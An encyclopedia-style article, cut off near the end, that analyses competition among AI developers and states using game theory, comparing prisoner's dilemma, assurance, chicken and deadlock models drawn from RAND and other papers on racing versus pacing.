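# The prisoner's dilemma and trust in coordination among AI developers and states

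## The games used to describe competition over AI

A handful of companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In 2026 the heads of several of them said publicly that the whole field should slow down, but they kept building. The usual explanation is that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma".

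The term "prisoner's dilemma" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It has an exact meaning, which competition over AI may or may not fit. Three related games, called assurance, chicken and deadlock, fit many of the same facts. The choice of game matters because a promise to slow down can be very valuable in an assurance game but is worthless in deadlock.

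### Companies inside a contest between states

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Each can race, which means developing AI as fast as possible at the expense of safety work, or pace, which means limiting the rate at which capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing does not mean halting training. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's call for pacing.

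The governments of the United States and China are also competing with each other. If only American companies were racing, Washington could order all of them to slow down, and none would lose its place to another. Regulation sometimes stops a race to the bottom in this way, but this is much harder to do beyond the borders of a sovereign state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes this point about AI in particular. No authority can impose rules on both Washington and Beijing. Competition between the two countries also limits what a government will do about the race among its own companies. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

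Amodei's plan has the same layers. First, one company opens itself to outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common standards and limits, with help from their governments because some forms of coordination among competitors are legally difficult. Finally, those governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, asks Washington to support international tools for slowing AI development. It describes both contests, saying that each company "and country" is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

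### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked at the RAND Corporation, which had recruited mathematicians after the Second World War to study military strategy. In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play a new game a hundred times in succession. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Albert Tucker later made up the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists, and the name first appeared in print in 1957. (RAND researchers came back to the game in 2025, with a model of the race to build AI of general human ability.)

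In Tucker's story, a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess.

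The table below shows a game between two AI developers, A and B. The first number in each box is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and for now only their order matters.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In game theory, the *temptation* (T) is the payoff a developer gets by racing while its rival paces, here 5. The *reward* (R) for pacing together is 3, the *punishment* (P) for racing together is 1, and the *sucker's payoff* (S) for pacing while the rival races is 0. A prisoner's dilemma is any game of this form in which T > R > P > S.

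If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore A's *dominant strategy*, meaning the better choice whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pacing.

That outcome is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If A switches to pacing while B races, A's payoff drops from 1 to 0. The outcome in which both pace is not an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by switching to racing.

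A does not need to guess B's intentions, because the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, A would race even if it were certain that B would pace, so mistrust is not what makes the players race.

### Three games that differ by one payoff

Changing a single number in the table produces each of the other games.

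| Game | T | R | P | S | Equilibria without random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both race |
| Assurance game | **2** | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both pace, or both race |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | **−1** | 0 | One races and the other paces |
| Deadlock | 5 | 3 | **4** | 0 | Both race |

Lowering the temptation from 5 to 2 produces an assurance game, also called the stag hunt after a passage in Rousseau. In it, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can leave to catch a hare alone. A developer now does better to pace if its rival paces (3 against 2) and to race if its rival races (1 against 0). Neither strategy is dominant. There are two equilibria, and both developers prefer the one in which they pace. Two AI companies would be in this position if each thought careless development so dangerous that it would rather have no race than beat a rival that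 had slowed down. Each would then race only if it doubted that the other would pace.

The game becomes chicken if the temptation stays at 5 and the punishment drops to −1, below the sucker's payoff. The ordering is then T > R > S > P, which *Evolutionary Dilemmas in a Social Network* (2007) gives under the game's other common name, hawk-dove. In the usual story, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. For AI developers, it would mean that a joint race is the worst outcome for both, worse than coming second. A developer sure that its rival will race should then give way. Each developer can therefore gain by looking reckless, since a company that convinces its rival it will never slow down gets the payoff of 5. Besides the two equilibria in which one developer races and the other gives way, there is a third in which each chooses at random. With these payoffs,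 each developer races two times in three, and both race four times in nine.

In deadlock, the punishment rises to 4, above the reward. Racing is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but both developers now prefer racing together to pacing together, so there is no dilemma. An agreement to slow down would leave both worse off in their own view. Companies would be in deadlock if they thought the dangers were small and the gains from speed were large.

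Whether players face a deadlock can depend on how much danger they see. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates this. In each round of its game, a player who develops unsafely against a safe rival earns 2.4 points, two unsafe players earn 2 each, two safe players earn 1 each, and a safe player facing an unsafe one earns 0.6. Each round taken alone is a deadlock, but unsafe players also build up a risk of losing everything at the end. Over a whole race, two safe players expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping the loss. The unsafe pair does worse once the risk passes about 13 per cent. So a developer who dismisses the risk may see a deadlock where one who takes it seriously sees a different game.

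### Which game do the public statements describe?

Axios explained its label by pointing out that a shared slowdown could make AI less dangerous, while a company or government that held back by itself might lose the race. In the terms of the table, pacing together beats racing together (R > P), and racing together beats being left behind (P > S). Both inequalities hold in a prisoner's dilemma and in an assurance game. The two games differ in whether a developer would rather race ahead of rivals who had slowed down or pace along with them, and Axios did not specify which in its explanation.

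Taken literally, an executive who says "we would slow down if the others did" is claiming to prefer slowing down together to racing ahead alone, which is the preference of a player in an assurance game. A player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would want the others to slow down but would race even if they did. That player would also have good reason to say the same thing as the executive, so the statement alone doesn't show which game the executive is in.

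Researchers also disagree about which game applies. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic scenarios for testing AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) includes a matrix in which racing dominates for both sides, but only to set out the pro-racing view, which it rejects because it holds that racing is not in the racer's own interest. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues derive several games from one model of two states, depending largely on how bad each state thinks a loss of control over AI would be. In one of these games, which a symmetric table cannot represent, the leading state pauses while the state behind it keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake.

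### Greed and fear

Two differences in the payoffs explain why a player might defect, or choose the uncooperative move (here, racing). *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls T − R *greed*, the gain from exploiting a rival who cooperates, and P − S *fear*, the loss avoided by not being exploited. In the prisoner's dilemma above, greed is 2 and fear is 1, and either alone would be enough to prevent cooperation. In the assurance game greed is negative, so fear is the only reason to defect, while in chicken the only reason is greed.

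Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) insist in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* that "greed" and "fear" refer to payoffs, not feelings, so even a sober, public-spirited board can face a great deal of greed in this sense.

Greed and fear call for different remedies, which Kitts and colleagues illustrate with examples from business. Competition law reduces fear when it compensates firms that have suffered from predatory pricing, and it reduces greed when it forbids monopoly, because firms then gain less by cheating. Quality standards such as ISO 9000 reassure a firm about its partners but do little to make cheating less attractive. Requiring a firm that cheats to pay damages to its victim reduces both fear and greed. In AI, inspections that show each developer what its rivals are doing would reduce fear. They would reduce greed only if developers caught breaking the agreement faced a penalty,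 such as a fine or a ban on selling their models.

If one developer visibly slows down first in an assurance game, its rival will follow, because a payoff of 3 is better than 2. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival will keep racing to get the payoff of 5. David Hume described this problem in the eighteenth century, using two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps the other, because the one who gets help first has no reason to return it, and both lose their harvests.

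Fear grows when there are more than two developers. Suppose that pacing works only if everyone joins, and that a company gives each of its four rivals an even chance of joining. The chance that all four will join is one in sixteen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a worse case, which it credits to the philosopher Philip Pettit. If everyone disarms except one, the holdout can subjugate the rest and leave them worse off than if nobody had disarmed. Anyone who believes that a large enough lead in AI would bring lasting dominance will see a similar danger in unilateral pacing.

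### Repeated play and the last round

Developers decide how fast to go with each new model, and they can respond to what their rivals did last time. This repetition can make pacing rational even when each round, taken alone, is a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose each developer follows a simple rule: pace until the other races, then race forever. Suppose also that after every round there is a probability *p* that the game continues. Two developers who keep to the rule expect 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *p*). One that breaks away gets 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*) in all. Keeping to the rule is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more. In general the condition is

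*p* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Game theorists call *p* the shadow of the future. The more the players stand to gain or lose in later rounds, the less a player benefits overall from a single betrayal.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If *p* = 0.8 and each developer chooses between following the rule and always racing, each expects 15 when both follow the rule and 5 when both race. If only one follows the rule, it expects 4 and the other expects 9. The payoffs are now ordered R > T > P > S, as in the assurance game. A long enough future therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust, but racing forever remains an equilibrium.

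The threat also depends on each developer noticing when the other breaks away. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, a study of cooperation between states, argued that the success of reciprocity depends partly on the ability to tell cooperation from defection. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same in a model of two AI firms. The prospect of future racing can keep both firms from racing now, but the longer a firm can hide its internal progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is to sustain pacing.

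In theory, cooperation fails if both sides know which round is the last. In that round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both race. Both can foresee this, and nothing they do in the round before can change it, so they race then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. It also applies without a fixed final date if both can work out a stage after which the future will be too uncertain to outweigh an immediate gain. Real people seldom behave this way. In long games of known length, they tend to cooperate much as they do when the length is unknown, until the last few rounds.

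That is only limited reassurance about AI. A developer that expected its next system to decide the competition permanently would believe it was already in one of those last few rounds.

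## When a single choice to race is a prisoner's dilemma

Whether competition over AI is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much the winner gains and how dangerous a race would be. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. In their model, a race to build AGI can be a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, depending on a single inequality.

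### The RAND model

Two countries each choose once between a baseline and an accelerated speed of development, without knowing the other's choice. Choosing the accelerated speed counts as racing because it takes resources away from reducing risk, and choosing the baseline speed counts as pacing. Exactly one of the countries will build AGI first.

Four quantities determine the payoffs:

- *A* is the payoff to the country that builds AGI first.
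- *B* is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later. The difference *A* − *B* is the first-mover advantage.
- *x* is the chance that a country that paces will still beat a rival that races. It is below one half. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance.
- *c* is the shared risk cost, which both countries bear if either of them races. It covers misuse of AI, loss of control over it and conflict between great powers.

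A country's expected payoff is *A* times its chance of coming first, plus *B* times its chance of coming second, minus *c* if anyone races.

| Outcome for one country | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| It races and its rival paces (T) | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* |
| Both pace (R) | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* |
| Both race (P) | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |
| It paces and its rival races (S) | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |

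Suppose the rival paces. By racing, a country raises its chance of coming first from one half to 1 − *x*, an increase of 0.5 − *x*. Coming first is worth *A* − *B* more than coming second, so the better odds are worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The country also brings the cost *c* on itself. Racing therefore pays only if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If the rival races, both countries already bear the cost *c*, so it no longer affects the choice. Racing raises a country's chance of coming first from *x* to one half. It gains the same (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), so it always does better to race.

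Both countries also prefer pacing together to racing together, because they avoid *c*. Only the comparison between T and R can go either way. If the inequality holds, T is larger and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is the larger side of the inequality, the game is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Deadlock and chicken cannot occur as long as *c* is positive and coming first is worth more than coming second.

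If *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, racing against a rival that paces raises the chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent. The better odds are worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

| | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 | 6.6 | 6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *c* = 2 | 5.6 | 6 | 4 | 2.4 | Assurance game |

Fear (P − S) is 1.6 in both rows, while greed (T − R) falls from 0.6 to −0.4 as the danger from AI grows. Even at *c* = 10, when two racing countries each expect −4, a country that paced alone would expect −5.6, so in this model danger alone gives a country no reason to hold back while its rival races. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even countries that agree about the danger would need ways to verify each other's restraint. They also extend the model to repeated rounds, in which the returns countries earn before AGI arrives matter too.

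### When the players differ

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risk the same way. Suppose instead that one country puts *c* at 1 and the other puts it at 2.

The optimistic country, in the first row of the table, races whatever its rival does. The cautious country, in the second row, would pace if its rival did, but it can see that the optimist will race. It would then get 4 for racing and 2.4 for pacing, so it races as well. One country's optimism about risk is enough to start a race between two countries, even if the other would have been willing to pace.

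More evidence of danger would not help if it reached only the cautious country, which would still race even if it raised its estimate of *c* from 2 to 20. The outcome would change if the optimist's estimate rose above 1.6, because the optimist would then want to pace too, provided it trusted its rival. An enforceable agreement would also work, even if neither country changed its estimate. The optimist expects 5 from a joint race and 6 from joint pacing, so it has reason to sign a treaty that binds both sides. Only a country that saw no danger would gain nothing from such a treaty. A cautious country that doesn't know how its rival sees the risk has a harder choice, which depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to pace.

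The same reasoning applies if the countries differ in what they stand to gain. A country that values winning more, or that can shift more of the harm onto others, may want to race when its rival would not. Roussel and colleagues add a difference in capability between a leader and a laggard. In their model, the temptation to race is greatest when the two are nearly level. A pause is rational in more cases when there is greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, because neither state can be sure that it would win by racing.

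Coming first may also be worth less than coming second, because a latecomer might copy the leader's work cheaply. Abraham and colleagues list this among the possibilities their model leaves out. If *B* were larger than *A*, racing would make a country more likely to get the worse outcome, so both countries would pace.

A larger simplification is that governments choose the speed and companies follow. If a company chooses for itself, *A* and *B* are its own profits and prestige, and *c* is only the harm it expects to suffer. The researcher Katja Grace noted in a 2023 essay for Time that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a great deal. Two American companies can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma over a prize that matters little to the United States, since an American company wins either way.

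### When each racer adds danger

In the RAND model, one country racing is enough to cause the full harm *c*, and a second racer adds nothing to it. This assumption is reasonable if all the danger comes from whichever system is finished first, but less so if any hastily built system could escape control, because two hasty projects would then be more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the risk.

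Suppose that the first racer harms both countries and a second racer adds further harm. A country gains by racing if the better odds are worth more than the harm its racing adds, which is the first harm if its rival paces and the further harm if its rival races. With *A*, *B* and *x* as before, the better odds are still worth 1.6.

| Cost from first racer | Cost added by second | T | R | P | S | Game |
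|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.6 | 6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 1 | 6.6 | 6 | 4 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 2 | 6.6 | 6 | 3 | 3.4 | Chicken |
| 2 | 0 | 5.6 | 6 | 4 | 2.4 | Assurance game |
| 2 | 1 | 5.6 | 6 | 3 | 2.4 | Assurance game |
| 2 | 2 | 5.6 | 6 | 2 | 2.4 | Pacing is dominant |

In the last row, each country does better by pacing whatever its rival does, so the problem disappears. If both racers add the same amount of danger, each country weighs the same gain against the same added danger whatever the other does. Either racing or pacing is then dominant, so an assurance game is impossible. The game becomes Chicken when the second racer adds much more danger than the first, as it might if the main risk were a war between two powers that were both close to winning.

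The last row also shows that danger can outweigh fear. A country would hold back even against a racing rival if it believed its own haste would add enough risk. Anyone who argues for racing because "they will build it anyway" is assuming that one more racer makes little difference to the risk.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies three companies that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them would wipe out the value of all three, but each counts only its own loss. Gan calibrates the model to a scenario in which development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the companies race, they get through the most dangerous period in 18 months. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe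 would be about 4 per cent.

Gan then asks how much of the gap in risk comes from the contest for first place and how much from each company's disregard for losses to the others. Removing the contest before the disregard closes more than 90 per cent of the gap. The figure depends on the order, because a company that ignores most of the danger also responds more strongly to the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent if the full-speed risk is 25 per cent. The scenario is illustrative and its risk figures are judgements, but the results suggest that shrinking the first-mover advantage could slow a race considerably. In an extreme case that Gan considers, every company publishes its findings at once, so none can get ahead and all slow to the pace they would have agreed on.

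### Safety by degrees

Developers can choose how careful to be, whereas the RAND model gives them only two options. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

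Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare what happens when teams know more or less about each other. For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these results:

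| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 42% |

When no team has any information, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's odds, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases it would have won anyway. With *n* teams, the two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. In the example it is exactly 1. With five teams it drops to 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The level drops because each team now has only a one in five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

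A team that knows only its own capability will take risks with safety if it is weak, because it would otherwise probably lose. In the example, it sets its safety level at half its capability.

When everyone's capability is public, the team in front wins, but it has to cut safety far enough that the second team gains nothing by undercutting it. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, which measures how hostile the teams are to each other's success. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more allows complete safety. The danger comes from close races that everyone knows are close. If *e* falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster with full information drops from 42 to 23 per cent, which supports measures that reduce hostility, such as joint projects.

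More information does not always make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues also find that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, identifies two opposing effects of revealing rivals' capabilities. Developers who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close may cut corners to win.

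Proposals to let developers inspect each other involve two kinds of information. These models deal with information about how capable a rival is, which can intensify a race. An agreement to slow down requires information about whether the rival is complying, which can calm the race. The two are hard to separate in practice, because an inspector who measures a company's computing power learns something about both.

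### More companies and fewer precautions

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Each firm chooses only once, like the teams in the 2013 model. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, they spend more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

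There is also a critical number of firms, above which they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Below it, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda explains why firms would race at a loss in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The same is true in the RAND model with *c* = 10, where racing brings −4 and holding back brings −5.6. An executive can therefore sincerely warn that AI may be disastrous and still build it as fast as possible.

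Two of the policy results are less obvious. When there are few firms in the market, giving each of them more resources can reduce the risk because they spend some of the extra on safety, so restricting computing power could backfire. If one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

That second result differs from the two-option prisoner's dilemma, in which a rival would keep racing. When companies can choose how fast to go, a rival can slow down without stopping. Gan finds a smaller benefit in the model of three companies. If one adopts the safer pace, the others slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. In both models, companies have a selfish reason to want rules that bind everyone. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about executives who call for regulation, saying they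 need not be acting out of public-minded restraint.

### Does the winner lose too?

Some writers reject the label altogether. In an ordinary arms race, the side with more weapons wins. Grace argued in the *Time* essay that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing can be the losing move. She compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but one person is tempted to sprint because someone clumsier might sprint first.

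*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Papenhausen, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, turns this idea into a small model. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning the race. A side that wins and keeps control of its AI gets *W*, and the loser gets −*W*. With probability *q* the winner loses control, and both sides get −*D*.

A side that builds alone expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. It prefers not to build if that is less than 0, which happens when

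*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

The game is an assurance game if the risk of catastrophe is above this threshold, and a prisoner's dilemma if it is below. The threshold is 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Papenhausen notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and that Altman and Hassabis have said it is not zero. Papenhausen argues that, by their own estimates, an agreement could hold without enforcement once each side was sure that the other would comply.

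The post's title overstates what its model shows. The model produces the same two games as RAND's, and which one applies again depends on how the gains from racing compare with the danger. Papenhausen accepts that someone who puts *q* at 2 per cent and *D* at nine times *W* is in a prisoner's dilemma. The post also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Papenhausen adds in a reply to a reader that if the loser's AI could cause one too, refusing to build might be the best choice when the risk is high, whatever the other side did. That matches the case in which a second racer adds a lot of danger.

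Boris Babic and Brian Wong make a different argument for the assurance game in Fortune (2026). They think countries can gain more by cooperating on AI policy, governance and trade than by competing. In the RAND model, this would raise the reward for pacing together. If cooperation were worth an extra 1 to each country, the reward would rise from 6 to 7, and even the optimist with *c* = 1 would no longer be tempted to race for 6.6.

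### The reply that the prize is decisive

People who expect little danger reply that if *c* is small, the temptation to race remains and pacing together gains little. Others grant that the danger may be serious but think the prize outweighs it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Papenhausen quotes, wrote in 2024 that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently, so any arms control agreement would be very unstable. The commentator Hunter Ash, also quoted in the post, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb without using it, but for those who fear AGI, building it is the same as using it. If a rival secretly builds AGI and controls it, other countries have no chance to retaliate. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the risk of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

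This reply combines two claims that affect the game differently. The first is that winning would be extremely good. A larger *W* raises the threshold, to 50 per cent when winning is as good as catastrophe is bad and to 80 per cent when winning is four times as good as catastrophe is bad. A reader of Papenhausen's post pointed out that a leader who expects to die of old age, and thinks superintelligence could prevent it, might value success that highly.

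The other claim is that losing would be unbearable. This matters if the rival might cheat, but it does not affect the threshold, because a country whose rival is holding back is not about to lose. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they regard guaranteed defeat as worse. But defeat is guaranteed only if the other side races. The argument therefore shows that fear of defeat is strong, which makes an agreement fragile and verification essential, but not that either side would break an agreement it knew the other was keeping.

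Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that is a reason for restraint, because a race to build it makes war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy more likely. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In RAND's terms, *A* and *c* would rise together, so a larger advantage need not make racing more attractive. Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent.

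A state that fears defeat may also have options other than racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where the uncooperative move is sabotage. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each state sabotages the other.

### What the models take as given

Models of this kind take the danger and the prize as assumptions, so they can show which game follows from a set of beliefs but not whether those beliefs are true. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent chance that racing ends in catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, while Gan's main scenario uses 75 per cent. On Papenhausen's formula, a 15 per cent risk makes the race an assurance game only if catastrophe is at least about six times as bad as winning is good. At 75 per cent, catastrophe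 only has to be a third as bad as winning is good.

The fact that players are racing does not show that they are in a prisoner's dilemma either. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that people can race even when racing is not in their interest, much as cities might hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates without knowing what was inside. Players who do understand their interests could race in a prisoner's dilemma, or in an assurance game in which they don't trust each other.

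## Models of a race that unfolds over time

A developer that slows down this year can speed up again next year if its rival does not slow down too. One-shot models leave out this option. Models with many stages show when the threat of speeding up again is enough to keep both sides from racing.

### A race that could end in any round

Abraham and colleagues turn their one-shot model of two countries into a repeated game. In every round, each country chooses whether to race or pace. The game continues to another round with probability *p*. Otherwise, AGI arrives, the game ends and the countries receive the one-shot payoffs. These depend on the prizes *A* and *B*, the slower country's chance *x* of winning and the loss *c* from the shared risk.

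In rounds without AGI, the countries still earn something from the AI they have built so far. Each earns *C* if both pace and *D* if both race. A country that races alone earns *F*.

Suppose first that each country picks a speed at the start and keeps it until AGI arrives. If the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, joint pacing can be stable only if *C* is larger than *F*, meaning that a country earns more before AGI arrives by pacing with its rival than by racing alone. That seems unlikely if the country that races alone has better AI to sell.

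Threats make restraint easier. The earlier rule of pacing until the other side races, then racing forever, is called a *grim trigger*. Under it, a country that defects gets the payoff from a permanent race, plus a bonus for having started one round early. Pacing is the better choice if

*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)](*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

The left side is the amount by which permanent restraint beats a permanent race. It equals the expected loss from risk that restraint avoids, plus the extra interim earnings, *C* − *D*, in each round before AGI arrives. The expected number of those rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*). The right side is the bonus for starting early, which is better odds of coming first if AGI arrives in this round and higher earnings if it does not.

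In this example, *A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 1, which make the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma. The other values are *C* = 1, *D* = 0.5 and *F* = 1.5.

| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round (*p*) | Gain from lasting restraint | Bonus for starting early | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 1.125 | 1.48 | No |

With these payoffs, restraint fails once *p* falls below about 0.41. A near finish undermines cooperation because a defector gives up fewer rounds of the benefits of restraint and is more likely to reach AGI before its rival can retaliate. When *p* is close to 0, the condition reduces to the one-shot test, *c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). When *p* is close to 1, the prize hardly matters, and restraint holds as long as *C* is larger than *D*.

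Abraham and colleagues keep *p* constant, though they note that it could change as knowledge accumulates. A falling *p* can destroy cooperation well before the finish, much as a known last round does. Suppose *p* is 0.5 in the first round and 0.2 in every later one. Both countries will race from the second round on, and both can foresee this. In the first round, a country expects 6.06 from pacing and 6.61 from racing, so it races. It would have paced if *p* had stayed at 0.5.

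### A safety threshold that rises

Racing carries the same danger in every round of RAND's model, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model the danger depends on how far AI has moved ahead of safety. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1.

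A disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The *hazard*, the rate at which disasters occur, can be constant or increase with the distance above the threshold. During a pause, existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up with them.

A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Each firm discounts future profits at rate *r*.

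Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always moves at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms stand:

- If they are level and below the threshold, both race up to it.
- If they are level and on the threshold, both move at speed *g*, so they stay on it.
- If they are level and somewhat above the threshold, both pause until safety catches up.
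- If they are level and far above it, both race, because waiting would cost too much growth and expose them to danger for a long time anyway.
- If one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader decides whether to let it do so immediately, later or never.

Firms that adopt the pacing strategy too late may therefore race all the same.

### When joint pacing is worth more than joint racing

The comparison is simplest if the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ. Suppose both firms start at the threshold and each earns profits at a rate of 1.

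If they pace, their capabilities grow at speed *g* and their profits at rate *g*(α − β). They face no danger, so each firm's discounted profits add up to

1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)].

If they race, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but a disaster may end them at any moment. The hazard reduces the value of future profits in the same way as a higher discount rate, so the total is

1/[*r* − (α − β) + λ].

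Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the first denominator is no larger than the second:

*r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* − (α − β) + λ.

The discount rate cancels, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both move at speed *g* instead of full speed. Joint pacing is better for both if the hazard is at least that large. With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, each firm gives up 0.5 in profit growth, and pacing is worth 0.4 to each. At a hazard of 0.7, racing is worth 0.37, so both would rather pace.

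This inequality ranks two joint outcomes. It does not show that a firm would choose to pace when its rival could do something else.

### Three levels of danger

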